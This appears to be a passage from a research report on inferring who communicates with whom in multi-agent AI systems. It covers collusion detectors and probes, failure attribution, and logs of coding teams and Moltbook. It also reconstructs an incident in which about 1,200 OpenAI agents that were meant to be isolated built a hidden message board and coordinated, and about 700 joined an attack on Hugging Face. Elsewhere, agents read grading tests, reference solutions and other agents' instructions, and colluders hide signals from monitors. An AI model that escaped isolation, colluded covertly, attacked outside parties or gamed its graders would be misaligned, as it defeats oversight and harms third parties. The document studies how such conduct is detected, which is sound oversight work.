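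In most tests with poisoned memories, the detector identified attackers with over 75% accuracy. On teams built with the role-playing framework CAMEL, accuracy was over 80%. These figures mean little unless we know what share of the agents were attackers. If one agent in eight were an attacker and accuracy counted every agent, a detector that never flagged any agent would score 87.5%.

Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, tested G-Safeguard and 24 other detectors on a different problem, ordinary mistakes by agents solving a simulated escape room. Every action had a known correct result, so the researchers labelled 17,180 actions automatically. About a fifth were wrong. G-Safeguard had an AUC of 0.83 with fully labelled training data and 0.80 when only 5% of the errors had labels. XGBoost, a general-purpose classifier that used features such as message length and ignored the graph,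 reached 0.88. Knowing the graph gave no visible advantage here, though it may help more against attacks that spread from agent to agent. Language models asked to spot errors without examples scored between 0.54 and 0.60, little better than chance.

Later detectors address some of G-Safeguard's weaknesses. *BlindGuard* (2025) needs no examples of attacks for training. *INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes attackers from the agents they have misled, so that the system can block the attackers and restore the others. It uses the graph to rule out implausible combinations, such as a misled agent that no attacker can reach. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard can act only after an attacker is inside the team, while *SAIGuard* (2026) tries to intervene earlier by simulating the state of the team's communication. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) is designed for systems that change over time, where a detector trained on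 old data gets worse because attackers adapt and new agents shift normal behaviour.

These detectors take the communication edges as given and classify the agents. Flagging solver 2 therefore doesn't show that it communicated with any particular agent. If solver 2 also shares an unlogged folder with solver 3, the two can still communicate through it after solver 2's recorded edges are cut.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

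After a failure, a developer wants to know which agent and which step to fix, but researchers define the responsible step differently. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also takes the earliest such error when a run contains several. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the responsible step is the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails.

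The two definitions can blame different agents for the same failure. Suppose the planner writes a bad plan, both solvers follow it and the checker approves their solutions. A better plan would have prevented the failure, so the first definition blames the planner. But failure became inevitable only when the checker approved the solutions, so the second definition blames the checker. Accuracy scores based on different definitions are therefore not directly comparable. *ASCon* (2026) allows more than one agent to be at fault, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure.

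Finding the error that caused a failure is harder than finding any error in a log. The DCFA paper argues that existing methods often pick minor slips, such as an incomplete search or a formatting error, that a later check would correct. In the escape-room tests, between 8% and 30% of wrong actions, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the team still solved. DCFA tries to avoid selecting such slips by building a graph of how the steps depended on each other, then reasoning about what would have happened if particular steps had gone differently.

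A rough calculation shows that a good error detector can still often fail to identify which step went wrong. Suppose one step in a run of 20 is wrong and the detector has an AUC of 0.88, as XGBoost did. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the wrong step gets the highest score only about 44% of the time. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) explains that real failures are often harder to attribute because one error leads to others that hide the original cause. In Ma and colleagues' tests on puzzles with several errors, detectors found the first error up to 4 percentage points less often than the same kind of error on its own. With fully labelled training data, they found errors in the middle of such a chain 12 points more often.

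Attribution also inherits any gap in the log. A mistake that solver 3 copied from an unlogged folder would appear to be its own.

### Detecting collusion from several agents' activations

Colluding agents can hide signals in ordinary-looking text. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, therefore looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. Their benchmark, NARCBench, starts with 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes on two options. The researchers ran each scenario once with four honest agents and once with two of the four colluding. The colluders had instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning.

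A simple classifier, called a probe, learns the direction d in the activations that best separates colluders from honest agents. An agent's score is s_i = z_i · d, where z_i is its activation vector. The researchers then combine the scores across the group. One of their methods takes the highest score. Another, for groups with two colluders, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest:

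S = (s_[1] + s_[2])/2 − (s_[3] + s_[4])/2

For scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and 0.1, S is 1.7. A third method averages the similarity of activations over all pairs of agents, without using the scores.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes only on committees and tested them on other tasks. In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through table talk, using a code the two had invented beforehand. The best method for each of four open models separated colluding from honest games with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. A text monitor did much worse. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones, when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

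Results were weaker on six other types of task, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. On these, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs at a false positive rate of 1%. That figure is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would give a rate of 2.8%. The probes did worse still when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one such test, pairs of agents sometimes approved each other's work without enough information to check it, and the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73 depending on the method. The researchers could not tell whether those agents had colluded or just judged badly.

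The overseer also needs access to every agent's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and so does anyone who runs an open model, but a company that uses a closed model through an API does not.

In NARCBench, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. Probes trained in the original way could not tell colluders from refusers (AUC 0.46). They also rebuilt the detector from *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which looks for agents whose activations differ from normal ones. The rebuilt detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

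Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among the negative examples. It caught 86% of collusion attempts before the vote at a 1% false positive rate. But when they removed the instruction from the text the model read, the probe's AUC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. A different probe, trained on agents that had all received the same instruction and chosen freely whether to join, kept an AUC of 0.73. It caught only 45% of attempts at the same false positive rate. These probes therefore detect some information about an agent's decision, but too little for a reliable alarm.

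Neither study shows who communicated with whom. Rose and colleagues test whether some subgroup colludes and treat identifying its members as a separate question. Mohsin and Rahman's best method identified the colluders exactly, without being given their number, but they attribute this mostly to the probe detecting which agents had the instruction. In an early version of their benchmark, a probe flagged every instructed agent that had no partner. A high score is evidence about one agent, so two high scores do not establish a link between agents. If four agents in a larger team all scored highly, the scores would not show whether they formed one group or two pairs.

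### Testing a group for coordination

Riedl's test needs only the agents' outputs, here the numbers they propose in the guessing game described earlier, which must add up to a hidden target. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), one measure of coordination is

S = I(V_t; V_(t+1)) − sum over agents of I(X_k,t; V_(t+1))

where I is mutual information, V_t is the group's error in round t, and X_k,t is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target. A positive value means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the individual guesses do when their contributions are added up. Some of the pattern then exists only in the combination of guesses.

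The measure, S, can miss coordination when agents duplicate each other. If the group's error carries 0.5 bits of information about the next error and each of ten agents carries the same 0.1 bits, S is 0.5 − 1.0, or −0.5, because it subtracts the same information ten times. To test whether a value is larger than expected by chance, Riedl compares it with values from shuffled data. One shuffle mixes up which agent made each guess. Another shifts the guesses in time, so that each agent keeps its own pattern but is no longer aligned with the others.

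Across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, the combined evidence for coordination had a p-value below 10^−16, but only about 3.5% of the groups were significant at the 5% level on their own. A well-calibrated test would flag 5% of groups by chance, so this test could not show which groups had coordinated. A second measure is calculated for pairs of agents, but Riedl reports only the median over the 45 pairs in each group. The results therefore describe groups in general and do not identify a link between any two agents. The agents in this game could not message each other, so there were no direct links to detect.

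### Coordination without communication

Riedl's game illustrates a general objection to inferring links from coordinated behaviour, which is that similar agents may coordinate without exchanging anything. Two people who must meet in a strange city without having agreed on a place may both go to the main station because it is the obvious choice, which game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to study how language models coordinate, including models of different kinds. Agents built on the same model should coordinate more easily than agents built on different models, because they are likely to find the same options obvious.

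Agreement can be a sign of honesty. The defence in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) picks the answer most consistent with a large enough subset of the others. It assumes that honest agents are a majority and that their answers cluster around the correct one. A collusion detector that treated agreement as suspicious would flag the honest agents this defence relies on.

Shared instructions can also lead agents to vote together without a private channel. In one part of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, the instructed agents had no private channel and each was told it was acting alone, though they could still read the public discussion. All of the instructed agents voted for the target option in 43% of runs, compared with 41% when colluders could plan in private.

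To test whether two agents chose the same option because they communicated, an overseer can change what one of them writes, as described in the section on theory. If both merely found the option obvious, the change should not affect the other agent. The test is harder to interpret when agents can affect each other indirectly. In Riedl's game, changing one guess changes the total, which may change the feedback to everyone. To look for a hidden direct channel, the overseer would change one agent's guess while replaying the original feedback to the others. If another agent's guesses still shifted over many runs, it would have to be getting information in some other way.

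None of these experiments has done this for individual links. Riedl randomised the agents' instructions, which shows that the instruction to think about the others affected coordination, but not who influenced whom. Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, which cut successful collusion from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction did not reduce it. The colluders evidently used whatever that direction represents, but the experiment did not reveal anything about their channel. Rose and colleagues' original definition of collusion required that removing a message would have prevented the harmful action. They dropped that condition because checking it requires rerunning the agents, which is not always possible. Investigators of a past incident will often be unable to rerun them too.

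### False links among 1,200 agents

The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that communicated in July 2026 form 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs. If few of these pairs communicated, a test for links with a 1% false positive rate would report about 7,200 false links.

If there are 600 real links and the test finds 90% of them, it reports 540 real links and 7,188 false ones, so 7% of its reports are correct. The table compares this result with three ways to reduce the errors.

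| Approach | Pairs tested | Real links reported | False links reported | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every pair once | 719,400 | 540 | 7,188 | 7% |
| Test only within 40 groups of 30 agents | 17,400 | 540 | 168 | 76% |
| Require two independent positive tests | 719,400 | 486 | 72 | 87% |
| Test 6,000 suspicious pairs, 300 of them linked | 6,000 | 270 | 57 | 83% |

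Grouping works this well only if all the real links lie within the groups, for example because only agents on the same server could reach each other. With random groups, about 98% of the links would run between groups and the test would miss them. A test for coordination in whole groups could narrow the search further. At a false positive rate of 1%, testing 40 groups produces 0.4 false alarms on average. If all the links lay in three groups and the test found those three, testing the pairs in the flagged groups would give fewer than ten false links. However, current group-level tests would probably miss some of the groups that contain links.

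If the agents communicate through a shared message board, the overseer can test whether each agent used the board instead of whether each pair communicated. This takes 1,200 tests and produces at most 12 false positives at the same rate. The tests do not show which agents read which messages.

Repeating a test helps only when the errors are independent. Two agents that use the same source will look connected in every test that doesn't correct for the shared source. If half of the false positives came from such pairs, about 3,600 false links would remain no matter how often the overseer repeated the test.

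A positive result is more reliable for a pair already under suspicion, because that pair was more likely to be linked before the test. This test is 90 times as likely to give a positive result for a linked pair as for an unlinked one (90% against 1%). For a random pair, a positive result raises the probability of a link from about 0.08% to about 7%. For a pair that already had a 5% chance of being linked, perhaps because both agents had opened the same file, it raises the probability to 83%. However, the narrower search in the table misses the 300 links outside the suspicious pairs.

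The 1% rate may be too optimistic. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between committee votes and code reviews, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. A link test with a 4% false positive rate would report almost 29,000 false links among 1,200 agents. The rate would have to be about 1 in 12,000 for nine in ten reported links to be real without any narrowing or repetition. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 36,000 independent unconnected pairs with no false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman's largest set of negative examples had 3,894 runs.

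## Measured communication in coding teams and on agent social networks

Some systems log who sends what to whom, so researchers can measure much of the communication graph instead of inferring it. They have done this for teams of coding agents and for Moltbook, a public social network for agents. Inference methods could be tested against these known graphs, if an edge means the same thing in the records as it does in the methods.

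### Who messages whom in a coding team

Destefanis and Aste recorded 1,902 runs in which up to sixteen Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote a small program. Any agent could message any other, unlike in teams with automatically designed graphs, where the edges are fixed. A server logged the sender, recipient, size and time of each message, and the agents' software logged which files each agent read and wrote.

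The researchers used two kinds of task. In the specification task, they split the description of one Python function into four parts and gave the parts to different agents, without telling any agent who held which part. In the pipeline task, each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps of a longer calculation and knew only which step came immediately before its own.

On the specification task, teams of two, four and eight agents sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages per run. On the pipeline task, the number of messages grew as team size to the power of 1.92, close to the square expected if every agent talked to every other. But much of this growth came from first contacts early in the run. On the specification task, the average number of messages per ordered pair of agents fell from about 3 in teams of two to 1.27 in teams of eight.

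On a sixteen-step pipeline, messages per run rose from 21.4 with four agents to 47.0 with eight, then stayed level at 46.8 with sixteen. Between eight and sixteen agents, messages to one named agent fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. The graph therefore depends heavily on how one counts broadcasts. Sixteen agents that each broadcast once form a complete graph if a broadcast is an edge to every recipient, but most of these teams have no edges between agents if broadcasts don't count.

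The next table excludes broadcasts and shows the average number of partners per agent. Two agents count as partners if either sent the other at least two messages.

| Agents | Specification task | Pipeline task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.92 of 3 | 1.57 of 3 |
| 8 | 5.47 of 7 | 2.99 of 7 |
| 16 | not tested | 0.28 of 15 |

The difference comes from the task. Agents working on a shared specification each need everyone else's part, while an agent writing one step of a pipeline mainly needs to agree on formats with the agents writing the adjacent steps. An observer who knows the task can therefore make a reasonable guess at the graph's density before reading any messages.

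The same setup sometimes produced different graphs. Destefanis and Aste collected data on 27 versions of the specification task twice, with identical prompts and the same model. The number of messages differed significantly in 13 of them, and in one case it fell from 31.4 per run to 2.0. None of the pipeline versions differed significantly between collections. Inference from repeated runs assumes a stable graph, so it should work better on tasks like the pipeline.

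In some teams, one agent's prompt named it the coordinator, but the other agents' prompts did not mention this, and no hub formed. The researchers looked for channels that carried far more of an agent's messages than an even split would. In teams of eight, they found none among 1,170 channels on the specification task and 2 among 1,077 on the pipeline task. For an agent with seven partners, the standard form of the test counts a channel only if it carries at least about 39% of the agent's messages, compared with 14% in an even split, so the test could miss a coordinator with moderately more traffic than the others.

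The coordinator title didn't help the teams succeed either. In a later replication with teams of eight, about three quarters of runs succeeded with or without a coordinator. Destefanis and Aste did not test a star network, in which all messages have to go through the coordinator, so their result applies only to coordinators in name.

### Communication through files

Some teams had to pass all their information through shared files. With eight agents on the specification task, this rule cut the tokens the agents wrote by about 42% (36% and 49% in two separate collections of runs), because an agent could write something once for everyone instead of repeating it in several messages. On the pipeline task, the rule increased output by about 10%, because agents there already passed their work through files and the rule only added overhead.

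A method that uses only messages would miss most of this communication. In the replication, the rule cut messages from 134 to 26 per run when agents held conflicting versions of the specification. In about a quarter of the specification runs under the rule, agents sent no messages, so a graph built from their message logs would have no edges, as with the team that built the C compiler.

A file log can fill in the missing edges. The simplest approach is to draw an edge from each agent that writes a file to every agent that reads it later, but this can add false edges. If solver 2 saves notes and the planner overwrites them before solver 3 opens the file, the edge from solver 2 to solver 3 is false because solver 3 has read only the planner's text. The same method works for a message board, such as the unsanctioned one that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, if the log shows who opened which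 post.

Agents also read files they were not meant to see. In the main experiment, they could open the grading tests, the reference solution and each other's private instructions. Agents opened another agent's instructions in 129 runs and the shared message log in 52. In 18 runs they opened files from a different run, and in 16 of those the files included a finished solution.

These reads undermine two assumptions behind inferring communication from agents' outputs. Comparing agents from different runs gives a baseline only if no information passes between the runs, and here some did. Agents also opened the reference solution in 77 runs, so some of the similarity in their code may come from that solution rather than from communication.

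When Destefanis and Aste replaced the hidden files with placeholders, agents still opened the placeholder for the test file in 80% of 244 runs and the one for another agent's instructions in 66%. An overseer should therefore expect some unplanned communication links wherever agents can reach each other's files.

### Messages that are unread or have no effect

Agents can exchange messages about a problem and still fail to solve it. One pipeline produced invoices in eight steps. The tax agent had instructions to pass on unrounded figures, and the formatting agent had instructions to round once at the end. Teams of two and four, in which one agent handled both steps, succeeded nine times out of ten. Teams of eight discussed rounding in all ten runs but never settled it, and every run failed.

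A recipient may also never read a message, or read it too late. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tests, in a randomised experiment, whether agents copy a teammate that cheats. In the teams with a cheating teammate, 332 of 420 agents read its message. GPT agents never did, because they submitted their work as soon as their tests passed. The message changed behaviour mainly in models that were still deciding what to do when it arrived.

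A log of sent messages would contain edges to all 420 agents, and a log of reads would contain edges to 332. The message influenced fewer still, and only a comparison with teams that had a silent or honest teammate can show that it influenced any. In a smaller set of teams that mixed models, 71.7% of agents cheated with a cheating teammate, 65.0% with an honest one and 60.0% with a silent one.

### Building a graph of Moltbook

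Moltbook opened in January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Accounts post in topic communities, comment on posts and vote. The public data do not show who read a post, who voted for it or who follows whom, so researchers build their graphs from posts and comments.

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied 15,083 accounts and 192,410 comments from the first twelve days. In their co-participation graph, two accounts share an edge if both posted in the same community. The weight of the edge is

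weight = sum over shared communities of 1 / (k − 1)

where k is the number of accounts that posted in the community. Sharing a community of five adds 0.25, while sharing one of 5,000 adds only 0.0002.

The co-participation graph has about 32 million edges among 10,191 accounts, or 62% of all possible pairs, mainly because so many accounts posted in one general community. When Price and colleagues excluded communities with more than 100 members, only 3,368 edges remained. Either version can link two accounts that never read each other's posts, so an edge is better evidence of a shared interest than of communication.

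The comment graph has an arrow from each commenter to the author of the post. The arrows show who paid attention to whom, but information may have gone the other way, since a commenter has presumably read the post. Nothing passes back unless the author reads the comment, and the data don't show whether that happened. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 91.4% of post authors never comment in their own thread. To turn the comment graph into a communication graph, one would have to reverse the arrows and treat communication in the original direction as uncertain.

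Attention on Moltbook is very concentrated. In the data of Price and colleagues, 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. Commenting is concentrated too, partly because of automated campaigns. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments, nearly all of them on one day. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. In the larger dataset used in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026), a single account wrote about 8% of 1.54 million comments. A hub in these graphs may therefore be a spam script rather than an influential agent.

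Reciprocity is the share of arrows that have a matching arrow in the other direction. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, reported a much higher value than Price and colleagues or Li:

| Study | Period | What counts as an edge | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | Comment on a post | 1.0% |
| Li | 14 days | Comment on a post | 1.1% |
| Holtz | 3.5 days | Comment on a post or reply to a comment | 19.7% |

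The studies define an edge differently, which may explain much of the gap. Holtz's figures imply about 8,200 replies to comments and about 6,900 pairs of accounts that replied to each other. If many of those replies were from post authors answering commenters, they would have created many of the mutual pairs, and a graph of comments on posts leaves those replies out. The studies also cover different periods, and Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post, compared with 1,000 for Holtz.

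All three values are low compared with the 20% to 70% that the papers cite for human social networks. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless concludes that information can travel efficiently, because the average path between two accounts was only 3.44 steps. The paper's own figures cast doubt on this conclusion, because nearly every account is in a group of its own. The graph has about 380 accounts, judging by its density, and splits into 366 groups in which every account can reach every other by following the arrows.

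### Whether a reply shows influence

A reply shows that one account addressed another, but not that the post changed anything the replying account did later. The reply may not even respond to what the post said. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of others, and *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that 65% of comments shared no distinctive vocabulary with the post above them.

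*Form Without Function* reports an average vocabulary overlap of 3.2% between comments and posts, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both texts. A comment of 20 distinct words that took half of them from a post of 200 distinct words would score only 4.8%.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for influence more directly. For each comment, they took the posts that the commenter wrote before and after it, for example 20 of each, and measured their similarity to the post that had received the comment:

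change = similarity of later posts − similarity of earlier posts

Subtracting the earlier similarity removes the effect of a lasting shared interest. A second calculation accounted for topics that were popular that day by using random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The two sets of results largely overlapped, and both centred on zero. Upvotes also had no detectable effect on what agents wrote about.

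If the test requires 20 posts on each side, it covers only very active accounts. About 95% of accounts in Sodano and colleagues' data had written 21 posts or fewer. Average similarity would also miss the transfer of a single fact, link or malicious instruction, which may matter more to an overseer than a change of topic.

*MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents, found signs of influence. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and threads with hostile early posts had more conflict in later replies. The upvote result is compatible with the null result of Li, Li and Zhou, because agents could post more without changing what they post about. The hostility result could instead be due to divisive topics that provoke both the early posts and the later replies. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) likewise treats reply links as evidence of association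 only.

### Who runs the accounts

Two Moltbook accounts may not be two independent agents. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that an exposed database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners. People could also post while posing as agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes one post, a command to create a cryptocurrency token, that appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. If one operator runs both accounts, the accounts may act alike because they have the same instructions, and a reply from one to the other may be scripted.

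Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. Many agents wake on a fixed schedule, so Li measured how irregular each account's posting was by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the mean gap. Li classified accounts with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts with at least five posts were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced.

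The threshold for autonomy is probably too strict. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. Its irregularity is √(1 − p), so it would have to post on more than three quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous. An agent that posted on one in five wake-ups would score 0.89 without any human involvement. Li's classification was also not significantly associated with signs of human involvement in the posts' content or in the owners' profiles.

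Even a perfectly regular account would not be independent of its owner, because people write the files that determine an agent's personality, topics and behaviour (*When Agents Talk*, 2026).

### Use as ground truth

The coding runs are the better test for inference methods because their edges come from logged events, except for file operations through the command line, and most setups have at least ten runs. The released tables give the time and size of each message but not its text, so they could test methods based on timing. Methods that compare wording would also need transcripts, which researchers could produce by rerunning the tasks with the released software.

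They would also need to choose teams on which linking every pair of agents scores poorly. If the edges to be found are the repeated direct contacts in the table above, that rule has an F1 of about 0.88 on specification teams of eight, 0.60 on pipeline teams of eight and 0.04 on the teams of sixteen. A high score on the specification task would therefore be weak evidence that a method works.

Moltbook offers far more text, and a researcher could remove the reply links and test whether a method recovers them. But a missing link shows only that one account did not comment on another's post. The account may still have read the post and used it. If a method detected this, the test would count a correct answer as a false positive, so Moltbook cannot provide a reliable false positive rate.

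Destefanis and Aste, Price and colleagues, and Holtz used their recorded edges to describe networks, but did not test whether a method could infer those edges from other evidence. *MoltGraph* (2026) is closer to a test set for such methods. It combines replies, shared threads and the owners' account names over time, but it is meant to help detect coordinated accounts, which can act together without replying to each other.

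## How investigators traced communication among OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to isolate every agent from the others, so the intended communication graph had no edges. But some agents improvised a message board inside an internal service for software packages, and about 1,200 used it. From 8 to 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

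Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reconstructed what happened with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of access to its models for the analysis. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report.

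Agents on a message board communicate through posts rather than direct messages, as the agents in Destefanis and Aste's coding teams did through files. Two agents are therefore linked if one read what the other wrote.

The investigators counted an agent as having read a post only if it did something with the post. An agent that listed the board's contents received the text of nearly every post so far, so counting everything an agent received would link almost every reader to every earlier writer. By the evening of 9 July the list had reached 14 megabytes, probably far more than any agent read with care. The investigators' edges therefore represent something closer to influence than to delivery.

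### From board entries to messages

OpenAI copied the relevant part of the service on 20 July. It contained about 20 million files and directories, but agents consistently began their messages with "zz", and only 1.2 million entries had that prefix. The investigators checked the rest with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like intentional communication. They then sorted the 1.2 million entries with text-matching rules:

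| Type | Entries |
|---|---|
| Pieces of 5,855 files | 1,048,169 |
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,597 |
| Questions and requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination, such as "hold" or "stop" | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | 3,146 |
| Uncategorised, probably mostly pieces of files | 81,751 |

METR reports about 63,000 messages, which matches the total for information, questions and results during the week of the incident. Including coordination messages and automated logs, the total is about 70,000.

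Without this sorting, any count of who communicated most would be badly wrong. A file took up 179 entries on average, so an agent that shared one large file would look like a hub.

### Matching messages to agents

Agents signed their posts with names they had chosen, and nothing stopped one agent from using another's name. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. On 13 July, after one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically. But only 19 agents had published keys by the end of that day, and they signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total.

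The investigators needed the agents' transcripts, which included their actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only a minority of the attack. The investigators picked 100 random messages, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced 25%, from which it estimated that the set's true coverage was roughly 30%.

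Missing transcripts remove edges faster than they remove messages, because tracing an edge takes both the writer's and the reader's transcripts. A random set covering 30% of activity would contain both for only about 9% of exchanges, compared with 81% at 90% coverage. The first set was not random, so these figures are only a guide, but they fit what happened. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was.

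For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 with the earlier ones. The investigators again sampled 100 messages and had an AI agent look for the exact action that posted each one. It found the action for 93. For another six it found the likely writer but not the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing a section from when the agent's container restarted. One agent whose transcript had such a gap remarked in its reasoning on messages it had written but did not remember sending.

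METR concludes that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The first figure is a best estimate based on finding 99 of 100 writers, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 94.6% to almost 100%.

The figure also counts messages rather than agents. A hundred missing agents that each posted once would account for about 0.14% of the messages, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss them. An agent that only read the board could not appear in the test, although the search for the board's address would probably have found its transcript.

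To find out who read each message, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through the transcripts in long sections. For each section, it picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. It also rated each read from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what the agent did. Matching writes to reads produced a database of about 110,000 messages, more than the board contained, partly because the database included failed posts and some duplicates. Because of the limit of ten reads per section, the graph is missing weaker links to agents that read many messages. METR published parts of the graph, such as a tree of assignments, but no complete list of who read whom.

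### Putting events in order

The board's entries had timestamps, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. To estimate when an agent read a message, the investigators looked for moments when the agent had seen the real time, for example after asking its computer for the date. They then assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced:

t = t_a + (t_b − t_a) × (k − a) / (b − a)

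Here t is the estimated time of step k, and the agent saw time t_a at step a and time t_b at step b. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, the formula places step 220 at 10:10. If one command between steps 200 and 220 had taken 20 minutes, that estimate would be much too early.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times and predicted them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of accuracy in long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

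A timestamp error of a few minutes can reverse the apparent direction of influence when agents react quickly, though it rarely matters for a project that lasts days. At least three agents seem to have worked out a technique shortly before the agent that made it popular, and METR notes that inaccurate timestamps might explain this.

Even accurate timestamps cannot show whether one agent copied another. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and another agent did the same about five hours later. METR treats the two mailboxes as independent inventions. The second agent's reasoning shows that it was responding to the clutter on the board and thought it was introducing a new convention. A method based on timing, such as NetInf, might well infer an edge from the first agent to the second anyway. Hours after the second mailbox appeared, another agent inspected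 an existing mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention and then created its own, which is much better evidence of an edge.

The reasoning also helps explain why OpenAI and METR give different times for the start of the board. OpenAI dates the first write to 16:01 UTC on 8 July in its technical report, while METR dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00. According to METR, the agent that founded the board had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create entries, and at first made only test entries. OpenAI's time probably refers to one of those tests.

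### The structure they found

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. About seven hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder shared its notes with this agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction).

This agent became a hub without anyone outside the group appointing it. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July. These shares are uncertain because METR counted the agent's assignments and the total in different ways. In Destefanis and Aste's coding teams, by contrast, an agent with the title of coordinator did not become a hub.

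Other agents often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big], directly or through others. The 95% confidence interval for that share is about 15% to 49%, or 180 to 590 of the 1,200 agents. Because the figure includes agents who received the work indirectly, it does not measure how many took assignments from PHASEONE[big] itself.

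The attack on Hugging Face had different hubs. PHASEONE[big] sent some related assignments but was not a main coordinator. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that only 25 joined because of a direct assignment or a division of labour. It also found that nearly all were looking for information about how OpenAI scored their tasks. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. If the classifications are right, a graph of assignments would miss most of what drew agents into the attack, because most were reacting to findings that others had posted for everyone.

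More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to communication, because the agents were mostly copies of one model with similar tasks and might have acted alike anyway. They needed information that only some of them had found, so it is unlikely that so many would have joined without the board. But METR analysed only agents that used the board, so it had no comparison group of isolated agents.

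### Gaps and errors in the evidence

The same agents had used another board about five hours before the main one, and some shared files through outside services. METR reports OpenAI's estimate that the main board captured at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the package service, and its own scans suggest that channels outside that service carried a small minority of all relevant communication. Still, two agents that moved to an outside service would look unconnected on the main board, so a network inferred from that board alone could miss their link.

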